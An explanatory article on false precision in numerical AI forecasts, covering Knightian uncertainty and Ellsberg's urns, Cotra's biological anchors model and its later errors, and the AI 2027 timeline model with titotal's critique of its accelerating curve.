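# False precision in AI forecasts and growth models: the critique, the replies and the effect on funding

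## What false precision means, and which AI forecasts are accused of it

Numerical forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) include the probability that AI will cause human extinction this century, the year in which machines will match human experts, and the rate at which automation will make economies grow. Critics accuse many of these forecasts of false precision, which means stating a number more exactly, or with more authority, than the evidence allows. Defenders answer that people will act on their beliefs about these questions anyway, and that giving an explicit number is the honest way to present such a belief. The dispute is partly about the old question of whether one-off events have probabilities at all, and partly about the newer question of how philanthropists decide what to fund.

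One disputed pair of figures comes from a 2022 exercise in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments on world events) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that months of debate brought the participants very little closer together.

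Both figures are degrees of belief, a rough measure of how strongly a typical member of each group expected extinction. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, as the blogger Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The figures cannot be frequencies, because nobody has a record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI and how many of them died out. Each figure is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so it need not be any one person's considered view. Economists were arguing about a century ago over whether a belief of that sort deserves two significant figures, or any figure at all.

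### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urns

The American economist Frank Knight gave the distinction its usual name. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too close to unique for anyone to form such a group. His best example was people's judgement about the future course of events. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when someone can name the possible outcomes but has no sound basis for giving them probabilities, and human extinction from AI looks like a clear case.

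Yet Knight also conceded a point that helps the forecasters. He wrote that when a person faces a single, isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person turns an opinion into a number of successes in a number of trials, and feels towards it as towards any other odds. The only decisions Knight could imagine a sensible person treating as wholly isolated were those with the person's whole fortune or life at stake, a description that fits decisions about human extinction rather well.

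In the same year, John Maynard Keynes went further than Knight. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) denied that every probability has a number, and even that people can always say which of two probabilities is larger. He drew his evidence partly from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which others had cited as proof that practical men can put a figure on anything. When the ship Waratah vanished in South African waters, reinsurance rates on her rose and fell with each scrap of news, and Keynes asked whether anyone could deny that quotations of 75, 83 and 78 per cent were largely arbitrary. Before the American presidential election of 1912, Lloyd's quoted 60 per cent on Wilson, 30 on Taft and 20 on Roosevelt. These figures are a bookmaker's prices with the profit included, and because they add up to 110 they cannot be the probabilities of three rival outcomes.

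Keynes gave the everyday example of going for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. He argued that rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, because the two signs cannot be measured on a common scale. In a later article, *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) listed the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention as matters on which "we simply do not know". He added that the need to act makes practical people overlook this.

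Neither man had shown that anyone behaves differently under uncertainty than under risk. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young American economist, did so with a thought experiment. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he asked readers to picture two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. The second holds red and black in an undisclosed proportion, anywhere from no red balls to 100. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn. But most would rather draw from the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or black. No probabilities fit those choices, because red and black in the second urn would each have to be less than 50% likely, and their probabilities must add up to 100%.

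A variant with a single urn makes the contradiction sharper. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Offered $100 on red or $100 on black, people commonly choose red. Offered $100 on "red or yellow" or $100 on "black or yellow", they commonly choose the second. The first choice implies

P(red) > P(black),

and the second implies

P(red) + P(yellow) < P(black) + P(yellow).

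Take P(yellow) from both sides and red is now less likely than black.

Ellsberg collected his answers informally, but many laboratory experiments have since found the same pattern. He was struck that sensible people kept to their choices after he had pointed out the conflict. Besides the prize and its likelihood, they seemed to care about how good their information was, which he called ambiguity. He expected ambiguity to be high where evidence is scanty or conflicting and where people's expectations differ widely, and his example was the results of research and development. This doesn't prove that the choosers are right, and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought they needed more practice with the rules.

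### Whether every belief has a number

These rules belong to the rival tradition, which holds that any belief that guides action can be expressed as a probability. The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey began it in a reply to Keynes, arguing that a probability may have a number even if people lack the insight to find it (Ramsey 1922). By 1926 he had a way to find it. He measured a degree of belief by how far someone is prepared to act on the belief, so a belief of one third would lead to a bet at two to one. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage completed the idea by proving that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as though they held one definite set of probabilities, which an observer could in principle infer from the choices. These subjective probabilities, or credences, are numbers from 0 to 1 that express how strongly someone believes something.

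On this view, a decision can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a government would pay at most $10 billion to remove a danger that would cost $1 trillion if it struck. If the government judges spending by expected monetary value, it is acting as though the danger had a probability of 1%. People who make the choices Ellsberg described are an exception, because no consistent set of probabilities fits those choices. Nobody would be left to collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so how likely people think extinction is can be inferred only from what they spend to prevent it.

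A law case that Keynes retold shows why people put a number on an uncertain chance, and what that number can leave out. In 1911 the English Court of Appeal had to value a lost chance. A newspaper had run a beauty competition with 6,000 entrants. Readers chose 50 finalists, and a theatre manager was to pick 12 winners from them. One finalist was not given a proper opportunity to attend the last stage, and she sued. The defence argued that the value of her chance could not be calculated because it depended on one man's taste. The court disagreed and treated her chance as about one in four, since there were 12 places for 50 finalists. Keynes noted that this left out evidence, including the fact that she had come top of her district. The figure was a fair enough basis for compensating her, but a poor prediction of what the manager would have done.

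Some writers on forecasting reject the division between risk and uncertainty and treat the two as ends of one scale. Even a gambler cannot be certain that a die has not worn unevenly, and someone with no data on a new virus still knows that it is more likely to kill under a million people than over a trillion. Knight and Ellsberg accepted part of this view. Knight allowed that the difference is not absolute, and Ellsberg thought complete ignorance "rare or nonexistent", though he insisted that considerable ignorance is common. By contrast, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein maintains in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024) that Knightian uncertainty is real and may bear on AI. The scale seems the better picture for AI forecasts, since experts know something relevant about all of them. Critics can still object that a forecast's number rests on very little, which is easier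 to check than the claim that the event has no probability.

### Two coins at 50%

People confuse three properties of a number in these arguments, and an example with two coins helps tell them apart. Suppose you know that one coin is fair and the other is biased, but you have no idea which way or how strongly. Your estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss should be 50% for both.

Precision is how finely you state the answer, and here it is the same for both coins. Accuracy is how close the answer comes to the truth. If the second coin in fact lands heads 80% of the time, 50% was inaccurate for that coin, though you could not have done better. Resilience is how little you would expect the probability to move if new evidence came in. If each coin comes up heads in eight of ten tosses, you still say 50% for the fair coin. For the other, if you began by treating every possible bias as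 equally likely, the rule of succession gives (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. That result depends heavily on the starting assumption. After one toss that came up heads, the same formula would give two in three, and Keynes thought it absurd to offer odds of two to one on the strength of a single instance.

Keynes had noticed the difference between the two coins in an example using urns, and called the quantity that differs the "weight" of an argument. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, and weight on how much evidence there is in total. Weight has some practical importance, though Keynes doubted it had much. It matters at least to anyone deciding whether to pay for more research before acting, because further evidence can change the second coin's 50% but will hardly change the first's. In these terms, false precision is quoting the second coin's 50% as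 if it had the weight of the first's. Adding a decimal place is only the crudest way to do this. But refusing to change a forecast doesn't make it resilient, because resilience depends on the evidence.

One remedy is to replace the single number with an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities used when the evidence does not single out one. The main argument for it comes from Ellsberg's urn with the 60 black and yellow balls. You know that the chance of red is one third, but the chance of black could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. If you also write down one third for black, you claim something you do not know, and the estimate for black looks as well founded as the estimate for red.

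The main argument against ranges, which the philosopher Adam Elga set out in 2010, is that they can lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose your probability for some event is "between 10% and 80%", and you are offered a bet that loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not. At 80% the bet has an expected loss of $5, so, being cautious, you decline. You are then offered the reverse bet, which wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. At 10% it has an expected loss of $7.50, so you decline again. Yet taking both bets would have paid $5 whatever happened. Defenders of ranges reply that a person who knows both offers are coming can plan to take the pair. That is true, but it doesn't settle what to do with a single offer, and most real decisions are of that kind. The tournament figures have the same problem, since the government in the earlier example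 acts at 1% and a range from 0.38% to 3% doesn't settle whether it should spend.

### The forecasts in dispute and who pays for them

Critics accuse two kinds of numbers of false precision. The larger group is probabilities, which include dated forecasts, because a date for advanced AI is normally the year by which someone puts its chance at 50%. This group includes the extinction figures, the "biological anchors" model, the timeline model published with the scenario *AI 2027*, and estimates of p(doom). The "biological anchors" model estimates when advanced AI will arrive from the amount of computation needed to train it. P(doom) is an informal term for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and some authors calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of several steps.

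The other kind of forecast accused of false precision comes from growth models, which are sets of equations that derive the path of output from inputs such as labour, capital, research and automation. Economists have used them to estimate what AI will add to GDP over a decade, and whether automated research could make growth explosive. Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky would dismiss much of this work. He reads Keynes as holding that models that assume calculable probabilities are irrelevant to how economies actually work (Skidelsky 2011, *The relevance of Keynes*). That seems too sweeping for a model that only derives what would follow from stated assumptions. Knight is a better guide. He defended simplified theory in economics, but wrote that its users forget the assumptions were unreal and draw sweeping conclusions from the results. Growth models lead to false precision when their growth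 rates are reported without the assumptions behind them.

Three funders have paid for much of this work, all of them close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also makes forecasts as well as funding them, and its own staff produced the biological anchors model. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Shortly before the collapse, the fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its published probabilities about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype.

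### The charge and the reply

Critics tend to run together three complaints that call for different evidence, and a critic may be right about one and wrong about another. The first is that the numbers lack a basis, because there is no reference class (a set of past events similar enough to estimate from) and the modeller has guessed the inputs. Readers can test this by checking where the inputs came from and how far the answer moves when they change. The second is that a minister or journalist who sees "3%" may treat it as being as reliable as an actuary's figure, whatever caveats the forecaster attached. This could happen even if the forecast had a sound basis. The third is that funders who like numbers may favour problems that yield them, such as the growth of computing power, over institutions and politics. This tendency, called measurability bias, could occur even if the funders understood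 every figure.

Defenders of numerical forecasts reply that without numbers, forecasters would have to use words such as "likely", which hide disagreement. Nearly everyone in the extinction debate could agree that the outcome is "unlikely but possible". That phrase would cover the superforecasters' 0.38%, the experts' 3% and the 33% that Astral Codex Ten's author had estimated, which is nearly ninety times the lowest figure. Ellsberg, who did not believe in a number for everything, made a similar point about cricket. If a throw of a die decides who bats first, with Australia batting first on a one and England on any other number, it is natural to say that England will "probably" bat first, and to explain "probably" by offering odds. But odds do not give the reasoning behind them. The tournament's participants had each other's exact figures and wrote millions of words of explanation, yet its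 organisers still listed as an open question why neither side had persuaded the other.

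## Biological anchors: dating advanced AI from computing power

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asked one of its senior researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to estimate when advanced AI would arrive. Her estimate was relevant to the foundation's own grants. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the foundation's wealth at $20 billion and guessed that this was most of the money in AI safety. Cotra's draft, which became the best-known forecast of its kind, ran to more than 200 pages and came with a model that other people could rerun. She posted it for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that the numbers were still changing. She also asked people not to share the main graphs separately, because the conclusions were not yet her employer's official view.

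### From brains to a date

Cotra asked when an AI project could first afford the computing power to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Training is the costly process in which a model learns from examples by trial and error. Researchers measure the total calculation it requires, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

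In its summary *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the reasons for concentrating on compute. Many methods that now succeed are decades old but became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them. Compute also has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. Earlier forecasts suffered from not having one. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues judged that most past attempts had not been very effective, perhaps because forecasters had tried to predict something as vague as general machine intelligence. They made an exception for a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended a graph of chess programs' ratings and correctly predicted that a program would pass the best human player in 1997.

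Nobody knows how much compute a transformative model needs. But the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation it took to produce that brain. The question has several defensible answers, which she called biological anchors, and she divided 90% of her confidence among six of them. The table gives her central estimates for a model trained with 2020 algorithms.

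| Anchor | What it counts | Compute needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-scale network on tasks lasting from a second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
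| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All animals' neural computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are far too low | Higher still | 10% |

The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest. Cotra based the evolution anchor on the assumption that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time, and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. She raised the raw figure for the lifetime anchor, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. The raw figure also implied that a training run as large as that of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had a substantial chance of producing transformative AI, which did not seem true.

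The three horizon anchors together carry 65% of the weight. They multiply the amount of calculation a brain does per second by the number of seconds of experience that training requires. A network with more adjustable values needs more examples, and each example has to run long enough to show whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This length of time is the horizon. It might be seconds for a true-or-false question and months for a research project. If every example has to run a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times more computation. Cotra considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary for lay readers by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, reports that technical reviewers found this part the most contentious. Some long tasks break down into short ones. For example, a model that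 has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by doing so repeatedly, without practising on whole essays.

The weights are Cotra's judgement. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected mainly to this "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. The anchors are rival answers to a single question, so at most one or two can be roughly right, and the weights, such as 30% for one and 5% for another, are not based on any measurement.

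Cotra then estimated what a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Without these trends, no developer could afford the kind of training Cotra had in mind for the hardest tasks, which in 2021 would have cost about a million trillion dollars by Karnofsky's estimate, far more than all the wealth in the world.

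The last step turns these trends into probabilities. For each year, the model finds the largest training run a developer could afford and adds up the weights of the anchors that run would meet. Suppose each anchor were a single point and a developer could afford the equivalent of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors would be within reach, and the probability would be 5 + 15 + 10 + 30 = 60%. Cotra actually spread each anchor over a wide range, so the probability rises smoothly, reaching about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The curve crosses 50% in 2052, but she rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

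### Which inputs the date depends on

Rounding deals with the crudest kind of false precision. It doesn't tell a reader how far the date would move if an input were wrong, and for that a simplified version of the sum is enough. As an illustration, take a largest training run of 10²³ FLOP, roughly what GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, required. Let a transformative model need 10³⁵, and let effective compute (compute multiplied up for better algorithms) grow tenfold every two years. Then

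wait = log₁₀(needed ÷ available) ÷ (factors of ten gained per year) = 12 ÷ 0.5 = 24 years.

If the true requirement is a hundred times higher, the wait grows by four years, to 28. If growth is half as fast, the wait doubles to 48 years. The requirement would have to be a trillion times higher to cause the same delay.

The requirement still matters, because at this rate the lowest and highest of Cotra's anchors are 26 years apart. But some anchors may be too high and others too low, so their errors can offset each other. Alexander found that the extremes cancel, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. An error in a growth rate, however, shifts every anchor's date in the same direction and gets worse each year. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out early on that such an elaborate model might depend on one or two inputs.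 He picked the continued fall in hardware prices, and mentioned the forecast of algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

Other users changed the inputs and got other dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, correcting what he thought wrong and arriving at a median of about 2030. A critic asked him why, if the same model can give either 2030 or 2050, its users don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. The exchange seems to me to leave the model with a real but smaller job than dating AI. -

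### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected advanced AI considerably sooner than Cotra did, attacked the whole approach in 2021.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from what was known of the retina, extended the trend in computer hardware, and concluded that machines would match human intelligence by about 2010. Supercomputers reached his threshold in 2008, close to his forecast, but nothing like human-level AI followed.

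Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how fast researchers' understanding grows, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of understanding. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power, but they know almost nothing about the requirement, and ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin the forecast. He also argued that brains and computers use computation differently, so the brain's consumption is a poor guide to what the first successful design will consume. He concluded that the biological comparisons carried almost no information about the date, and that combining six of them did not help. He added a jibe known as Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, as the 2050 median in Cotra's 2020 report did.

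The jibe about Platt's law is the weaker part of the critique. Karnofsky replied that the record of past forecasts does not fit the law closely, and that people who had studied Cotra's report held medians ranging from under 15 years to his own 40. But so wide a spread suggests that the report does little to fix the date. The main objection has had mixed success. Yudkowsky suspected that models built like GPT-3 would level off not far beyond it, and that a new approach would make Cotra's quantities irrelevant. Alexander judged that by 2026 no such shift had occurred and progress had mostly kept following compute. But Yudkowsky had also argued that dates would be earlier than Cotra's, whether because existing methods succeeded quickly or because somebody found better ones, and opinion has since moved toward his view.

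### A bound or a best guess

Karnofsky's main defence was that the report was meant to set a soft limit on how late advanced AI is likely to arrive, not to name the year. He made this case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) and repeated it in his reply to Yudkowsky. He conceded that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra modelled, and that compute is probably not the only obstacle. But he argued that once a developer can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one.

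From this he put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, and could sympathise with estimates from 25% to 75%. He put the chance by 2100 at two in three, and would accept anything from one in three to 90%. He put the chance by 2036 at 10% or more, and found it hard to sympathise with estimates above 50%.

The last of these does not follow from the argument, because a limit on how late something will happen gives no reason to think it won't happen early. Karnofsky supported the 50% ceiling on other grounds, such as the number of uncertain developments that would have to happen within 15 years. He also told Yudkowsky that the report gives people who expect AI soon for unrelated reasons no positive argument to change their minds.

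The evolution anchor is a rather uncertain outer limit on the date of advanced AI. Many people treat it as the safest anchor because a developer could in principle repeat what natural selection did. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Cotra counted only the animals' neurons and left out their environment, which a simulation would also have to compute. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects estimates that include the environment, ranging from 10⁴⁵ FLOP to 10⁶⁰ for a molecular simulation of the whole Earth. At the illustrative rate of tenfold every two years, those figures would put the anchor's date back by 8 and 38 years. The median would hardly move, since the anchor has a weight of only 10%.

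Most readers seem to have taken the report as a forecast of the date. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra, introduced it as a probabilistic model of when powerful AI might appear. An early commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* compared it to climate models and thought everyone should derive their dates from variations on it, whereas Karnofsky used climate models as an example of what it was not. Reading the report as a forecast was reasonable, because although it contains the argument for a soft bound, it also advises treating the probabilities as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky's own lay summary called the method the best available for making a "best guess". Using the report to set a bound is sensible, but its headline encouraged a more ambitious use.

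### Dates from priors alone

Cotra started from measured trends, whereas a companion report for Open Philanthropy, published by Tom Davidson in 2021, deliberately set most of the evidence aside. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began and learned each year only how many researchers and how much computing the field had used, and that nobody had yet succeeded. He asked what probability this person should give to success by a certain year.

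The rule of succession, applied earlier to the biased coin, gives a simplified illustration of this approach, though Davidson's method was more refined. If each of the 64 years from 1956, when the field held its founding conference, to 2020 counts as a failed attempt, the chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%. If the count starts in 2012 instead, when the current methods took off, the same rule gives 1 − 9/25, or 64%. The estimates differ only because of the chosen starting year.

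An empiricist in the tradition of David Hume would object that people learn what causes what only from experience, so evidence about how real systems behave should count for far more than any starting assumption. Davidson listed the omission of such evidence as the first weakness of his report. The exercise is a poor guide to the year advanced AI will arrive, but it can still be useful against someone who puts the chance at almost nothing without giving a reason.

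### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the fullest account of the model's errors. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections for the following years. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's figures.

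The biological anchors forecast was close on spending and hardware prices, so it more or less anticipated the boom in data centres. It did not account for training runs getting longer. Its largest error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was nearer 200%. Measured in factors of ten, this error accounts for roughly three quarters of the forecast's shortfall.

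Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other input. She based it mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute successive image-recognition models needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on a transformative model would be slower than on a narrow task that many researchers could work on directly, so she lengthened the halving time. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task on which most of the gains had already been made, and later research found much faster progress on hard ones. Even the unadjusted rate, about 68% a year, would have been far too low.

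In a simple calculation, the assumed growth rate moves the date by about ten years. The medium-horizon anchor is about 11.5 factors of ten above GPT-3. If growth never slowed, a rate of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 21 years, around 2041, and 10.7-fold a year would close it in 11, around 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because her trends slow down and level off. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model, the result was 2030.

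This tests the model's inputs but not its date. Astral Codex Ten counts 2030 in the corrected model's favour because it agrees with current opinion, which could also be wrong. If an obstacle outside the model delays transformative AI until 2050, Cotra's date will have been right by accident.

The retrospective does trace the false precision to the growth rates. Cotra was open about her uncertainty over the compute requirement and spread it over thirteen factors of ten. But, as the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn complained, she entered the core growth rates as fixed values. Her resulting curve gave less than a 10% chance of advanced AI arriving by the dates many forecasters now consider most likely. Hobbhahn, with two more years of data than Cotra, had also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He could dispute her number only because she had written it down,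 which counts in favour of explicit models.

### What the model leaves out

Cotra's probabilities describe when a developer could afford a certain training run if trends continued undisturbed. As she acknowledged, they do not account for wars, regulation or a company's decision to hold back an AI model. She thought her model would overstate the chances of advanced AI in the next few years, when regulation or a lack of suitable data might delay a run that a developer could afford. She thought it would understate them late in the century, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build advanced AI by then.

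If there is a one-in-five chance of a disruption that delays everything by 20 years, the probability of transformative AI by 2050 falls from 47% to roughly 39% (0.8 × 47% + 0.2 × 8%). The change is noticeable, and anyone using the 47% to plan for 2050 should make a similar adjustment. The adjustment would not have fixed the forecast, because disruptions push the date later, while correcting the errors found so far moves it earlier.

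Other factors the model omitted would make advanced AI arrive sooner. Companies chose to train models for longer, and Karnofsky warned in 2021 that profits from AI could pay for more computing power and better algorithms, which would bring in more profits. He therefore thought the report slightly understated the case for transformative AI by 2036.

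## AI 2027: a published timeline model, its critic and its revisions

Cotra had to guess how much computing power advanced AI would need. By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate a more direct measure of AI ability, the length of task that AI systems can complete. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario relied on the task-length measure. Scott Alexander wrote the story, and technical appendices gave the reasoning behind it.

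*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the appendix on dates, estimated when a leading company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. A system qualifies if the company can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty copies for every human research engineer, each working thirty times as fast as the best engineer. The forecasters expected such a system to speed up AI research substantially. In the scenario it arrives in March 2027, earlier than Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and Lifland's of 2030. The group set the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's median while they were writing.

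### From 15 minutes to ten years

The starting point came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then tests AI systems on the same tasks. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully 80% of the time. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that the idea of a horizon goes back to Cotra's report on biological anchors.

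The forecasters started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025 and which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every three and a half months from 2024 onward, though the faster rate was based on few data points. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2.5 and 9 months.

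Jurkovic and Lifland then estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic said six weeks of working time. Lifland said ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects could probably automate large coding jobs. He set his estimate higher because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were competent but seldom top experts or familiar with the code.

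A working year has 2,000 hours, so getting from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that takes six years, until 2031. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes ten doublings, which gives the end of 2028. Two assumptions bring these dates forward. The first is that AI will speed up algorithmic progress, from about 1.1 times the 2024 pace at the start to 8.5 times (Lifland) or 5.5 times (Jurkovic) when the superhuman coder arrives. The second is that the doublings may get faster. Lifland gave this a 45% chance, with 45% for steady doublings and 10% for doublings that get slower, and Jurkovic's weights were similar.

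A computer then drew a value for each uncertain input from its range, calculated a date, and repeated this many times. It added around four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than those they release. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027, and 80% of the simulated dates fell between October 2025 and 2039.

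Lifland put more weight on a second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds separate delays for skills the benchmark doesn't test, such as working in very large codebases. With it, his median was December 2028. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch put their own inputs into the same model and got 2032.

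### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

Most of the later argument concerned the option in which doublings get faster, which the forecasters called superexponential. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that 3.645. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

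0.9ⁿ is above zero for every n, so the total never reaches 45 months, which is ten times the first doubling time. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into that period.

| Doublings completed | Months since the start | Task length in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 4.5 | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | 131 years |
| 50 | 44.8 | 140 billion years |
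| Infinitely many | 45 | Infinite |

The curve starts in April 2025 and becomes infinite around the start of 2029. That date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each later one shortens, not on the 15-minute starting point. Suppose the best AI system of 2025 had managed only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times shorter. With a constant doubling time, reaching 15 minutes would take more than 13 years. On the accelerating curve, the lower start delays Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months.

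The threshold also matters little. Lifland's is more than eighty times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds 29 months with steady doublings but less than eight on the accelerating curve. Changing the 10% has a larger effect. Leaving aside the help AI gives to research, Lifland's threshold arrives after 37 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, after 51 months if it takes 5% less, and after 28 if it takes 15% less. The forecasters gave no measurement to support the 10%, and the April simulation never varied it. The first doubling time comes from data and some judgement, but the forecast date comes largely from the shape of the curve, because it moves by nearly two years with an input that nobody has measured.

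### The critique

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025), drew wide attention to the curve's weakness. The forecast's appendix contained almost no equations, so titotal worked out the curve's formula from the verbal description and the published code. For 2030, the formula gave a horizon that was a negative number with an imaginary part, because the curve reaches infinity before then. A Reddit user had meanwhile run the simulation itself with the 15-nanosecond starting horizon. The most common date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

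As titotal accepted, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. But they wanted a reason to prefer this one, and found those offered weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. If so, the older models were finished earlier than the graph shows, and progress has been slower than it looks. Another was the recent speed-up in METR's data, which could equally be a one-off jump or a new steady rate.

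The critic also ran the model backwards. Its equations implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. With the model's implied speedup included, the accelerating curve did not match METR's past measurements at all. Even the option labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially once AI began helping with research.

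To show how weakly the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable values, to METR's points. They fitted almost equally well, but one became infinite by 2030 and the other reached a horizon of a few months. Another graph showed six curves that put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never, each with a plausible reason for trusting some points and ignoring others. METR's own steady trend gave 2031 with Jurkovic's threshold and 2035 with Lifland's.

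Two complaints were about presentation. The appendix showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used date ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves. Alexander and Kokotajlo also used a chart on the *AI 2027* website to show that new AI systems were on trend, but the model had not produced that chart. In its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, instead of 10%, and the chart left out METR's two earliest data points, which would have made the fit look worse.

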